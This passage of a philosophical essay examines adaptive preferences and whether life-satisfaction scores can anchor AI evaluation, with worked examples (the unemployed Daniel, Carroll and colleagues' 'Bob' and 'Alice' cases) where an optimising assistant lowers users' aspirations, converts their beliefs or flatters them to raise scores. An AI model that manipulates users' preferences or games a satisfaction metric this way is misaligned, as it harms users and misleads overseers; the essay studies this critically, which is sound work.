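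A girl who has never imagined going to school has not given up a wish to go, so hers is not a case of sour grapes, but she is the kind of person Sen worries about. Nussbaum and Khader can include her, but only by relying on a view of what a good life contains, which they must then defend to people who disagree. None of these definitions clearly covers the man who gave up the cello. He could have learned to play, so the option was open to him, and nobody needs a cello for basic flourishing. An AI system could therefore narrow the lives of comfortable people a good deal without producing what these writers call an adaptive preference.

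There is some evidence that deprived people want less, but it is limited. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey that has followed British people born in 1970. Among 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. The development researcher David Clark concluded in 2009 that the available evidence gives "only limited support" to the adaptation argument and is hard to interpret. Burchardt's finding is also about young people's choices rather than their happiness, and people can want less without being any happier.

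### Wants, feelings and answers

Adaptation can change what people want, how they feel or what they say about how they feel. Suppose a woman's family forbids her to work outside the home. Ten years later, she may no longer want to work, so her preference has adapted. She may still want to work but no longer be miserable about the ban, so her feelings have adapted. Or she may be as miserable as ever but rate her life satisfaction higher than before, because she now compares herself with women who are even worse off. Then only her report has adapted, which economists call rescaling.

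These changes cause trouble for different people. If her preference has adapted, a desire theorist has to say staying at home no longer frustrates her desires. A hedonist can say she is still badly off as long as she feels bad, but if her feelings adapt, the hedonist has to treat that as a real improvement. An adapted report misleads anyone who relies on surveys, whatever they think wellbeing is.

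### The axiological and epistemic arguments

Critics of satisfaction measures often run these possibilities together. Van der Deijl (2017), in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*, a doctoral thesis, finds two arguments in Sen's examples, both directed against the view that subjective wellbeing is a measure of wellbeing as a whole. He calls one of them axiological, because it concerns what is good for people:

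1. Deprived people who seem happy are genuinely happy.
2. Their wellbeing is not correspondingly high.
3. So genuine happiness and wellbeing are different things.

If this argument succeeds, theories that equate wellbeing with a mental state, such as pleasure or satisfaction with life, are false. He calls the other argument epistemic, because it concerns what we can know:

1. The deprived people in Sen's examples are not happy.
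2. They report that they are happy.
3. So reported happiness is a bad indicator of genuine happiness.

The arguments start from opposite claims about whether these people are happy. Both conclusions can be true, since some deprived people may be happy while others only say they are. One person may be happier than her circumstances suggest and also report more happiness than she feels. *Which Problem of Adaptation?* (2017), the article from which van der Deijl's chapter comes, points out that Sen's writings support both arguments. Sen sometimes treats happiness as too shallow a standard for wellbeing, and sometimes says that people's perceptions can blind them to their own deprivation.

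The epistemic argument requires that people can be wrong about how happy they are. Van der Deijl thinks this can happen in two ways. In a content error, a person overlooks part of what she is judging, such as stress that she has stopped noticing. In a scale error, she knows how she feels but uses the numbers differently from other people. It is hard to see how someone could be mistaken about whether she is satisfied with her life, so content errors about life satisfaction may be impossible. Scale errors would still be possible, because two people can mean different things by "very satisfied".

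He then restates the epistemic argument in terms of scale errors. People who adapt change the standards by which they judge their happiness, so comparing the reports of people who have adapted to different degrees is a poor way to find out who is happier. This version is better than the original because it doesn't assume that deprived people are unhappy, which nobody could establish without already having a trustworthy measure of their happiness.

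### Which argument is more serious

Van der Deijl considers the epistemic argument the greater threat to satisfaction measures. He doubts many deprived people are genuinely happy, because they are more often ill and overworked and lose people they love too soon. They also tend to die younger, so even those who are happy every day tend to have less happiness over a lifetime. He concedes that illness and bereavement may matter less if happiness means satisfaction with life.

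He also thinks that the axiological argument begs the question. Someone who believes that wellbeing consists in happiness has no reason to accept that a happy person is doing badly, and may find the suggestion paternalistic. Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, whom he quotes, reply to Sen that if happiness is people's ultimate goal, we should worry about the ills people do not get used to, such as pain and noise. Epicureans, Stoics and Buddhists have long taught that people live better when they want less. Philosophers' intuitions conflict on this, and van der Deijl doubts that more examples will bring them to agree.

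He supports the epistemic argument with a thought experiment, also from Fleurbaey and Blanchet. Over the next century, Europe stagnates while North Americans become ten times as rich and live twice as long. Europeans would surely change their idea of the best possible life, and would report much lower satisfaction although their own lives had hardly changed.

This example supports van der Deijl's argument less than he thinks. The Europeans might report less satisfaction because they now expect more of a life rated 10, as he supposes, but they might also actually become less satisfied, and the example doesn't show which. He also thinks that changed standards explain why people in the poorest countries report the least happiness. That works only if they judge their lives by the standards of rich countries, whereas the people in Sen's examples have learned to judge by lower ones.

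Van der Deijl admits that he cannot say how large the problem is. Survey answers are usually considered valid because they correlate with unemployment, facial expressions and the risk of suicide. But how happy people *think* they are would correlate with these things too, and he can't see what researchers could measure that follows only actual happiness. He is too pessimistic, because corrections based on remembered satisfaction give a rough idea of how far the scale may have moved, though they rest on doubtful assumptions.

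He is right about which argument should persuade more people, but the axiological argument would be the more serious objection if it were sound, because better surveys could not answer it. His doubts about it also fit some people better than others. Because deprivation hurts, he doubts that deprived people are happy, but someone can lose something valuable without any pain. The man who gave up the cello is healthy and well fed, and we have little reason to doubt that he is content, so any objection to his life has to be axiological. But this man has lost far less than Sen's labourers and housewives, so fewer people will feel that his life has gone badly.

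### Four hard cases

A widow in a village where custom gives widows the worst food and little say in the household might rate her life satisfaction at 7. If she is hungry and tired most days but compares herself with other widows, the epistemic argument applies. If she has found real peace, only the axiological argument is left, and a critic has to explain why peace is not enough. Questions about meals, sleep and pain would help distinguish these cases, because she is less likely to have changed what she means by "I did not eat yesterday" than by "satisfied".

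Outsiders may also be wrong to think that the widow has adapted at all. LibreTexts lists three mistakes that Khader warns against. One is to mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, when the widow may know exactly how unfair her position is but see no way to change it. Another is to overlook a trade-off, as when she puts up with bad food because the household protects her children. The third is to fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Khader therefore wants aid workers to discuss with people how a suspect preference affects their lives before trying to change it.

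The danger of misjudging is greater with disability. Suppose a woman lost the use of her legs at 30, and at 45 has work she likes, close friends and a flat that suits her. She also answers 7. Panel studies find that satisfaction recovers slowly and often incompletely after a disability, so her answer is atypical but not rare. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people with severe disabilities rate their wellbeing surprisingly highly. The paper suggests that many of them now see the disability as part of who they are, rather than as something that happened to them.

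The axiological argument would apply to this woman only if her life were going worse than she feels it is. An outsider may believe this because he pictures the first weeks after the accident, or thinks mainly of what she cannot do. She has fifteen years of evidence that he lacks. Klausen and colleagues draw on Schramme's distinction between relative and absolute harm. The woman may be worse off than she would have been without the accident, which is a relative harm, and still have a good life. She can therefore truthfully answer 7 and also want the broken lift in her office repaired. Her contentment is no reason to leave it broken. In the same way, we can believe the widow when she says she is at peace and still object to the custom that leaves her hungry.

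Unlike Elster's fox, who could not reach the grapes, a monk who left a comfortable career for a bare cell gave up something he could have kept. On the capability view, he is not deprived as long as he has a real opportunity to live otherwise. But after forty years he may have no savings, trade or living relatives, and be as unable to leave as the widow is. Few people would say that losing his last alternative made his contentment suspect. He chose this life when he had alternatives, which seems to be what matters, and a satisfaction rating does not record that. A monk whose parents left him at the monastery when he was six is much closer to Sen's examples. The epistemic argument applies to both monks in one respect, because a monk and a stockbroker who both rate their satisfaction 9 may have very different lives in mind as a 10.

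In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Users forget they are plugged in and believe everything is real. A user who answered 10 would be reporting her feelings correctly, so the epistemic argument does not apply to her. Most people still hesitate to say her life is going perfectly well, and van der Deijl thinks even firm believers in mental-state theories must feel some of this unease. A desire theorist can explain the unease, because a user who wants her experiences to be real does not get what she wants, even if she never finds out.

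The user of Nozick's experience machine, however, has not adapted to anything. Her experiences are superb by standards she has not lowered. If something is wrong with her life, the problem is the illusion, which suggests that adaptation may not be the problem in the other cases either.

### Judges who have known both lives

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, proposed a way to compare lives that does not depend on how content people are. He held that one pleasure is better than another if people who know both well prefer it, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He thought it better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and said that a fool who disagreed knew only his own side of the question.

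Some interpreters think Mill meant that no quantity of a lower pleasure can make up for a higher one, and others think he was making a point about evidence. Van der Deijl (2016), in *What happiness science can learn from John Stuart Mill*, argues that on both readings only someone who has had two experiences can fully compare them. His example is a person who has never been in a committed relationship and expects it to be dull and restrictive. If she later enters one, she may find it far more enjoyable than being single yet report no more satisfaction than before. According to Qizilbash (2006), in *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill*, Mill's contrast between contentment and happiness suggests one way for a utilitarian to deal with adaptation.

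Sen relies on much the same test when he predicts that rural Indian women will value freedom once they have had it. The test also favours the judgment of the woman who lost the use of her legs over the outsider's, because she has lived both with and without a disability. Someone disabled from birth and the outsider have each known only one of these conditions.

Finding a neutral judge of two ways of life is difficult because living the second changes how a person sees the first. A woman who has moved from a village to a city may look down on village life partly because she has got used to the city. People who have lived both ways are also seldom typical. Former monks, for instance, probably include many who were never suited to monastic life.

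Mill's test creates a further problem for a satisfaction standard, because his judges may prefer a life that leaves them less content. People who learn to read may find out how much they have missed and report less satisfaction, yet not wish to be illiterate again. A designer who relied on their satisfaction scores would count a successful literacy programme as a failure.

### Adaptation that helps and adaptation that harms

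Klausen and colleagues think psychologists have treated adaptation too much like getting used to bright light or noise. They distinguish eight ways in which people keep or regain their wellbeing after something bad happens, many of which involve thought, effort or help from other people. The table combines some of these and gives one helpful and one harmful example of each kind. Some examples come from their interviews with older people, and others are invented.

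| What changes | For good | For ill |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation | Traffic noise no longer bothers a man | He grows numb to other things as well |
| Judgement | A woman remembers her first cooked meal with pride, though her mother screamed at her for it | A care-home resident makes light of his low mood, and nobody treats his depression |
| Priorities | A widowed man seeks new company and comes to like people he once had no time for | A girl stops wanting the schooling that her family denies her |
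| Self-image | Someone identifies with a minority culture | Someone resigns herself to being stupid |
| Practical coping | A mobility scooter lets a man visit his old friends | A man avoids every place where he might need help |
| Support from others | Care staff keep a resident from brooding or drinking | They keep her ignorant of something that matters to her |

Klausen and colleagues conclude that no form of adaptation is good or bad in itself, but their examples suggest some ways to tell good adaptation from bad. The woman who is now proud of her first meal still remembers the screaming, but she also sees what her fright had hidden from her, that cooking a meal alone was an achievement for a child. A resident who makes light of depression is leaving a fact out. It also matters what else people could have done, since repairing a leaking roof is better than learning to ignore the drips.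 A satisfaction score doesn't help answer either question, because good and bad adaptation can produce the same number.

Most of us would want our own child who suffered hardship to feel it as little as possible. But Klausen and colleagues point out that we might prefer a whole population not to become immune to hardship, because people would then stop complaining and nothing would change. They admit that this concern is about the consequences of contentment and may have nothing to do with how well the contented people are doing. It is still a serious concern for anyone who uses satisfaction scores to decide what to fix.

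Some philosophers deny that adaptation is a fault. Van der Deijl says Donald Bruckner and Fred Feldman defend the view that a person who adapts to bad circumstances really is better off for it. The economist Richard Layard draws a practical conclusion, that people should look for good things they will never fully get used to. David Enoch objects only to preferences that people have not formed autonomously enough, and expects disagreement about which ones these are. On Enoch's view, if anything is wrong in the case of the man who gave up the cello, it is how the assistant changed his mind. L. W. Sumner similarly counts satisfaction as wellbeing only when it is informed and autonomous.

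### Adaptation as a fitting response

Alex Gregory defends adaptation on different grounds. An emotion can fit its object or fail to, as fear fits a spreading cancer but not a house spider. In *Take in Your Hen*, Gregory (2026) asks whether people who get used to things are making the mistake of having emotions that don't fit. The title comes from a children's story about a woman who finds her house too small. On a wise man's advice, she fills it with animals and then turns them out, and the same house now seems enormous to her. It seems she must have been wrong about the house either before or after.

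Gregory thinks she need not have been. He starts from the natural rule that people should be happy to the extent that their circumstances are good. But people can only feel so happy, while there is no limit to how good their circumstances can get. If happiness had to be proportional to goodness, nobody should ever be happy, because any finite amount of good is less than 1 percent of an unlimited scale.

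The rule could instead require full happiness at some fixed level of goodness. If that level were paradise, people in the real world should never be more than slightly happy. If it were the life of a fourteenth-century labourer, most people today should be almost as happy as they can be, whatever happens to their love lives or football teams. Gregory concludes that the level has to move with what is realistic for each person. It also has to move fairly quickly, or one great success would leave people unable to respond to further good news.

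He gives an example with numbers. Clean drinking water makes a person's circumstances good to degree 4. For someone who has never had it, 80 percent of full happiness is fitting, but once it is commonplace only 55 percent is. He gives no formula, but this one fits his figures:

H = 100 · (1 − e^(−g/L))

H is the fitting level of happiness as a percentage, g is how good the person's circumstances are, and e is the constant 2.718. L sets how good things must be before happiness levels off, and it rises as people's prospects improve. With g at 4, H is about 80 when L is 2.5 and about 55 when L is 5. Gregory says the same reasoning applies to bad things. Someone who develops arthritis should be sad about it for a time, but if she stayed that sad forever, she could not respond properly to anything worse.

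Gregory claims to defend only some kinds and speeds of adaptation. He asks whether happiness is fitting, which is a different question from whether it is good for people.

He also leaves open what should set the level, which might be a person's own past, how things could easily have been, or what was recently probable. If the widow's past sets the level, her calm is fitting, because she has had little for years. If the level depends on how things could easily have been, she may have good reason to be unhappy, because her relatives could easily give her better food. Sen's complaint was that people in her position learn to have "realistic" desires, and what is realistic for her depends on how other people choose to treat her.

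If Gregory is right, people who have adapted may be making no mistake, but their happiness is then a poor measure of how good their lives are. In the formula, a person whose circumstances improve from 4 to 8 while L doubles from 2.5 to 5 should be about 80 percent happy both before and after. Likewise, if someone's life became half as good and L fell by half, she would be right to feel as happy as before.

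## How an AI system could raise reported satisfaction without improving lives

People usually adapt to a loss by themselves or under pressure from those around them. An AI system that talks to someone every day could also cause her to adapt. It could change what she expects of life, whom she compares herself with, or how she feels on the day a survey arrives, and her reported satisfaction could recover even though nothing else in her life had. AI-shaped contentment is satisfaction that an AI system produces in this way, without improving the person's life.

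The possibility of AI-shaped contentment is the basis of an argument against using life satisfaction as an anchor:

1. An anchor must keep its meaning even when the system it judges can influence the people who supply the readings.
2. Reported satisfaction depends on people's aspirations, comparisons, mood and use of the scale as well as on their circumstances.
3. Widely used AI systems can change these things.
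4. Some of these changes leave people with fewer real opportunities.
5. So reported satisfaction can hold steady or rise while people's lives get worse, and it does not qualify as an anchor.

The conclusion also assumes that someone with fewer opportunities is worse off. People who equate wellbeing with satisfaction will deny this, but they also have reason to distrust satisfaction scores that an AI system could raise by changing how people use the rating scale.

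### A worked example

Daniel, an invented warehouse worker, rates his life by a simple rule:

report = 7 + (circumstances − aspirations)

Suppose Daniel's reported life satisfaction is 7 plus his circumstances minus his aspirations, both scored from 0 to 10. Both start at 6, so he reports 7. Then the warehouse where he works closes and he can't find another job. His circumstances fall to 3 and his reported satisfaction falls to 4. Over the following months, an AI assistant he talks to every evening encourages him to expect less. He comes to think that nobody his age finds work and that a day of television is a good day. His aspirations fall to 3 and he reports 7 again, though he is still out of work.

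Suppose that a system can raise Daniel's reported satisfaction in two ways. Improving his circumstances by one point takes 5 units of effort, because the system has to find vacancies, help him retrain and persuade an employer. Lowering his aspirations by one point takes 1 unit, because the system only has to talk to him.

| Situation | Circumstances | Aspirations | Report | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
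| Before the closure | 6 | 6 | 7 | |
| After the closure | 3 | 6 | 4 | |
| System restores his circumstances | 6 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| System lowers his aspirations to 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| System lowers his aspirations to 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for the highest score using the fewest resources, would lower Daniel's aspirations. That would take 6 units and could bring his reported satisfaction to 10. Getting his old life back would take 15 units, and he would report 7. The top-scoring system would therefore leave him unemployed and without aspirations.

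In practice, each additional change of the same kind tends to take more effort. If raising Daniel's circumstances by x points takes 4x² units of effort and lowering his aspirations by y points takes y² units, the system can recover the three points with the least effort by raising his circumstances by 0.6 and lowering his aspirations by 2.4. The system's developers could point to real help it had given Daniel, but four fifths of his recovery would come from the system lowering his aspirations.

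These figures are invented, and for some problems real help is also the easier way to raise reported satisfaction. An assistant that corrects a mistake in Daniel's benefit claim may raise his income in ten minutes, whereas persuading him that he doesn't need the money could take months. A system optimising for reported satisfaction would therefore correct the claim. The danger that it would choose persuasion instead is greatest where real help is slow and expensive, as it often is for unemployment and loneliness.

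Daniel's aspirations might also have fallen without an assistant. If they moved halfway toward his circumstances each year, he would report 4, 5.5, 6.25 and 6.6 in successive years. A useless assistant he began using just after the closure would then seem to have raised his satisfaction by more than two points in two years. However, German men who stay unemployed have remained less satisfied for as long as researchers have followed them. Their low scores are some of the best evidence that satisfaction data can detect serious harm, and an assistant that lowered their aspirations would remove that evidence.

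### Objections to the premises

People can manipulate any measure. Schools teach to the test, and hospitals can reclassify deaths. The first premise is therefore best read as a claim about how easily a system can change a measure without changing what it stands for. An AI assistant cannot lower the death rate by talking to people about death, and falsifying the death register would be a crime that leaves traces. But it might well raise reported satisfaction by talking to people, because they judge their lives partly from what they have been hearing.

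Few defenders of satisfaction measures would reject the second premise, but they can reply that circumstances affect scores far more than the other influences do. People in poor countries, and people who become poor, report low satisfaction, so lowered standards do not hide severe deprivation. This is a good reason to trust satisfaction data about large and sudden harms. It is less reassuring about AI, because a single product will probably change average satisfaction by a small fraction of a point, which a modest shift in mood or expectations could offset. The known links between satisfaction and circumstances were also found when hardly anyone was trying to raise the scores directly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control.

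The third premise needs evidence that AI systems can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The researchers had assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing a person fell by 10.3 percentage points among people who talked about personal matters, but hardly changed among those who kept to impersonal topics. The shift therefore seems to come more from the kind of conversation people had than from a month of using a chatbot.

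In two experiments, people spent five minutes telling either a chatbot or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of the chatbot group said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a stranger. Talking to the chatbot increased this preference even among people who had originally asked for a person.

These are statements about future choices, not records of actual ones. The analysis includes fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the four-week trial, and those who disliked talking to a chatbot may have been the most likely to leave. A changed preference can also be a sensible response to experience, since participants in the short experiments found the chatbot more supportive, on average, than they had expected. A preference about whom to confide in is also a small part of what someone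 expects from life. The third premise is plausible but only partly tested, and only trials that measure wellbeing can show whether satisfaction scores also change.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an older experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed in their own, although the effect on each person was tiny. People may also fail to notice that a system has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, tailoring the advice to participants' context changed their decisions but had no detectable effect on how they rated the AI. Lower ratings might have indicated that participants had recognised the influence and objected to it.

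One philosophical objection to the fourth premise is that lowering someone's aspirations does not, by itself, take away his opportunities, because those depend on the world and not on what he wants. The man who no longer wants to play the cello can still learn it. But many opportunities need upkeep. If Daniel stops applying for jobs, his skills and references go out of date, and in five years employers who would have hired him will turn him down. Someone who takes her troubles only to a chatbot may eventually have fewer friends to take them to. Contentment can also remove the pressure that would have made other people act. If all the former warehouse workers report a satisfaction of 7, the town council has little reason to look for a new employer, so the assistant may help make the loss of jobs permanent.

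### Intent and drift

Developers might train an assistant directly on its users' satisfaction ratings, which could leave users contented but diminished even if nobody at the company wanted that. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high ratings, so if people rate conversations more highly when the assistant has soothed them, it will become more soothing. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe how this produces sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. People reward agreement more consistently than correction, so a model trained on their approval learns to agree. Answers about life as a whole arrive too slowly to train on, so in the near future developers are more likely to optimise ratings of single conversations as a stand-in for life satisfaction.

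Markets can produce a similar result even if no developer trains on satisfaction. Suppose ten companies sell assistants that differ slightly by chance. Some remind people of their plans, and others don't. If people enjoy the second kind more and keep paying for it, most assistants in use after a few years will be of that kind, even though every company meant well. Kazeev and Phan make a similar point about honesty, that users would discard an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch.

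Markets favor products that people like and keep using, but these may not make people satisfied with their lives. A habit-forming product can keep its users while making them miserable, and satisfaction data would help to detect this. Market selection moves people toward contentment shaped by AI only where the products they enjoy also make them content with less.

A government that judged AI by the national average of life satisfaction would exert much weaker pressure, since the average moves slowly and has too many causes to show officials which assistant to promote. The average could still mislead them without anyone intending it. If people's expectations fell along with their opportunities, the average would stay level and officials would leave a harmful system alone. Raising the average would take deliberate effort. For example, a government that ran a national assistant and wanted a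 better figure before an election could instruct it to remind citizens how much worse life is abroad, perhaps without saying anything false.

### Systems that influence the preferences they serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of why training can favour influencing users. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than continually urging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy diet, and she ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might have been horrified.

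Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. The ordinary version consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward. In the extended model, the reward function also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world, and the same event can score differently under different θs, so someone has to decide which θ to use when judging those actions.

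Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current standards, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that scores each step by Bob's standards at the time, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second. If the average score per step is higher after the change to the second state than the best average the system could achieve without it, any optimal system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change, even if the advantage is small. For example, if a change in someone's standards loses 5 rating points at first and then adds 0.1 points a day, the gains offset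 the loss after fifty days. Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. A system that planned further would avoid clickbait because it loses people's trust after they click, but one that considered only the next click would show it because it pleases them at first.

They then compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts and apply them in a table to the man who wanted to learn the cello until his assistant made his evenings easier.

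| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The man as he is each evening | It pays to make him easier to please |
| Final | The man as he is at the end | He no longer cares about the cello, so he approves |
| Initial | The man as he was at the start | The assistant keeps pushing the cello even if he comes to hate it |
| Natural shifts | The man as he would have become without the assistant | It gives up on helping him to want better things than he would have |
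| Constrained real-time | The man each evening, as long as his wishes develop as they would have anyway | The assistant can do very little |
| Myopic | The man tonight, ignoring all later evenings | An easy evening may still please him most |
| Privileged | One version of him that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of him, none of whom may do worse than without the assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

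A yearly satisfaction survey follows the real-time rule, because people answer by the standards they have that day. A single survey at the end follows the final rule, which leaves even more room for influence. The initial rule, which scores Daniel by his original aspirations, would solve his case, because he would score 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 whatever the assistant taught him to expect. But it requires a measure of his circumstances that does not depend on what he wants, and it would hold him to his old standards even if he had good reasons to change them.

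These results come from small invented cases, which prove that a rule can fail but don't show how often it would in practice. Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions, and how they change, are known. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing a rule is difficult even with perfect knowledge. A real system would know much less, which limits how precisely it could steer anyone.

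### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences, and propose constraints on how. One caps how fast and how far a system may move someone's preferences from the path they would have taken under some baseline. Both caps are necessary. If an assistant could lower Daniel's aspirations by 0.1 points a month with no limit on the total, he would be content with unemployment after two and a half years.

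Another constraint requires that the person endorse what happened in retrospect. Daniel and the would-be cellist might both pass this test, because they would be judging by the standards their assistants had given them. Under the remaining constraints, the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate or set their immediate wants against their deeper values, and it must keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Keeping options open would protect Daniel best, because he is losing options.

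A cap on how far preferences may move, whatever the direction, would restrict an assistant that helped a man out of an addiction as much as one that led him into it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, and that somebody must then decide which changes are improvements.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) makes that decision openly. Ruan warns that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", and therefore defines a system's value as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. By this definition, the assistant that lowered Daniel's aspirations created no value. As with an objective list, though, someone has to decide what flourishing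 includes.

### Therapy, religion and advertising

People changed one another's standards long before AI. A therapist may help a perfectionist expect less of herself, Stoic and Buddhist teachers encourage people to want less, and advertisers encourage them to want more. If we accept these influences, it is unclear why the same influence from an AI system should discredit life satisfaction as a measure.

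We cannot determine mathematically which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose Bob is terrified of flying, and a system persuades him to take one flight. He scores that flight at −100, but afterwards he enjoys flying and scores each flight at +100. Most people would want the system to influence him.

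Such numbers leave out much of what makes the therapist acceptable. Her patient asked for the change and knows it is happening. Professional rules forbid her to lie, the treatment usually ends, and the patient can go to someone else. A good therapist also encourages people to lower their standards mainly when the standards are unreasonable or the circumstances can't improve. If Daniel had lost his sight instead of his job, helping him build a life as a blind man would be good care, and his recovery to 7 would reflect it. Teaching him to expect less when he could still work would be bad care, even though he would also report 7.

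Religion fits this pattern less well. Many believers grew up in their faith and never chose it, they can lose their families if they leave, and some religious teaching has led people to accept conditions they had good reason to resent. But believers can read the same texts and argue about them, while users whose private assistants each adjust their expectations a little differently may have nothing in common to argue about.

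Advertising fails most of these tests, since few people ask for it and the advertiser profits from the change, but it tends to *raise* aspirations. If an advertisement had raised Daniel's aspirations from 6 to 7 while he still had his job, and he bought nothing, his reported satisfaction would have dropped from 7 to 6. Satisfaction scores would count against the advertiser and in favour of an assistant that reversed this effect, which a defender of satisfaction measures can fairly call a strength.

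Honesty looks like a promising way to separate good influence from bad, but an honest system may still be able to change someone's standards. Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge advice by its results, such as whether a business survives, and not by users' approval. They recognize that a system trained only on results would learn to deceive people for their own good, because comforting falsehoods often work. For example, patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to stick to it. Kazeev and Phan therefore require the system to be honest even when a lie would help. They still let it choose its framing and emphasis, so an assistant could tell Daniel every evening about real people who are worse off than he is.

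The comparison shows that some AI-shaped contentment may be harmless or even good, as when an assistant helps a newly blind man change his hopes. The argument against the anchor still holds, because it requires only that good and bad influence can produce the same score. Therapists also rely heavily on patients' reports, but consent and professional rules make those reports easier to trust. Everyday assistants have fewer such safeguards, and a popular one could shift millions of people's standards in the same direction, leaving fewer people with the old standards to notice the change.

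### Getting used to real benefits

Satisfaction scores can also miss lasting improvements. Suppose Daniel never loses his job, and an assistant finds him a better doctor and teaches him a trade. His circumstances rise from 6 to 9 and his reported satisfaction from 7 to 10. If his aspirations move halfway toward his circumstances every year, he reports 8.5, 7.75 and 7.4 over the next three years, although he has kept everything he gained.

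Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, apply this idea to people's satisfaction with AI products. Their equation for a user's reference point is the one Frederick and Loewenstein used for the adaptation level, with the AI's capability, C, in place of the person's circumstances. They also propose that satisfaction follows the logarithm of capability, S = k · log(C) + b, so each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction.

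Under the logarithmic equation alone, users of an AI that kept doubling in capability would become steadily more satisfied. Only the moving reference point brings their satisfaction back down. Ganuthula and colleagues offer no new data, and satisfaction with a product is very different from satisfaction with life. They do cite research on earlier technology in which users' satisfaction fell after the initial period even though the systems performed as expected.

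If people get used to AI as they seem to get used to higher incomes, satisfaction surveys will understate what it does for them. Some benefits may barely affect the answers even at first. An AI system might help design a vaccine that prevents thousands of deaths a year, and most of the people it saved would never know they had been in danger.

An assistant can even lower someone's reported satisfaction by improving their life, as a literacy programme might. If an AI tutor raised a woman's circumstances from 3 to 5 and her aspirations from 3 to 7, her reported satisfaction would drop from 7 to 5, and a system optimising for that score would stop the lessons.

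A researcher would learn more by taking a useful assistant away than by surveying contented users. If Daniel's aspirations had risen to 9 and his circumstances fell back to 6, he would report 4, three points lower than before he had the assistant. But people who give up a drug or a compulsive game also feel worse for a time, so the drop alone wouldn't show that the assistant had been good for him. The researcher would also have to ask what he could no longer do after losing it.

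## What studies of AI use show about reported wellbeing

To find out whether AI has made people content with worse lives, a researcher would need evidence that the same people's reported wellbeing held steady or rose while their lives got worse by some other measure. Most studies of AI use collect only reports of wellbeing, usually about loneliness or mood rather than life as a whole. These studies are still relevant to the argument's factual premises, which are that reported wellbeing depends on more than circumstances, that AI systems can change people's standards and moods, and that people sometimes lose opportunities as a result.

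Many people already use AI in ways that could have these effects. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a sample of 2,028 British adults matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8 percent did so every week. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

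### Loneliness

The most favourable results come from measurements taken minutes apart. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people rated their loneliness before and after a daily conversation with a companion chatbot, a program used as a friend or partner. Loneliness fell by 7.61 points from an average of 36.64, or about a fifth. Participants had expected a smaller drop. The drop shrank over the week.

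Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins caring. If so, answering a daily survey made people report less loneliness, so their answers depended on more than their circumstances, as the second premise claims.

Effects are much smaller in longer trials. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. With roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a large effect but not smaller ones.

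Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more. This doesn't show that the effect was harmful, because the scale counted help and harm alike. Someone who thought Replika had made her a better friend would score as high as someone who thought it had driven her friends away.

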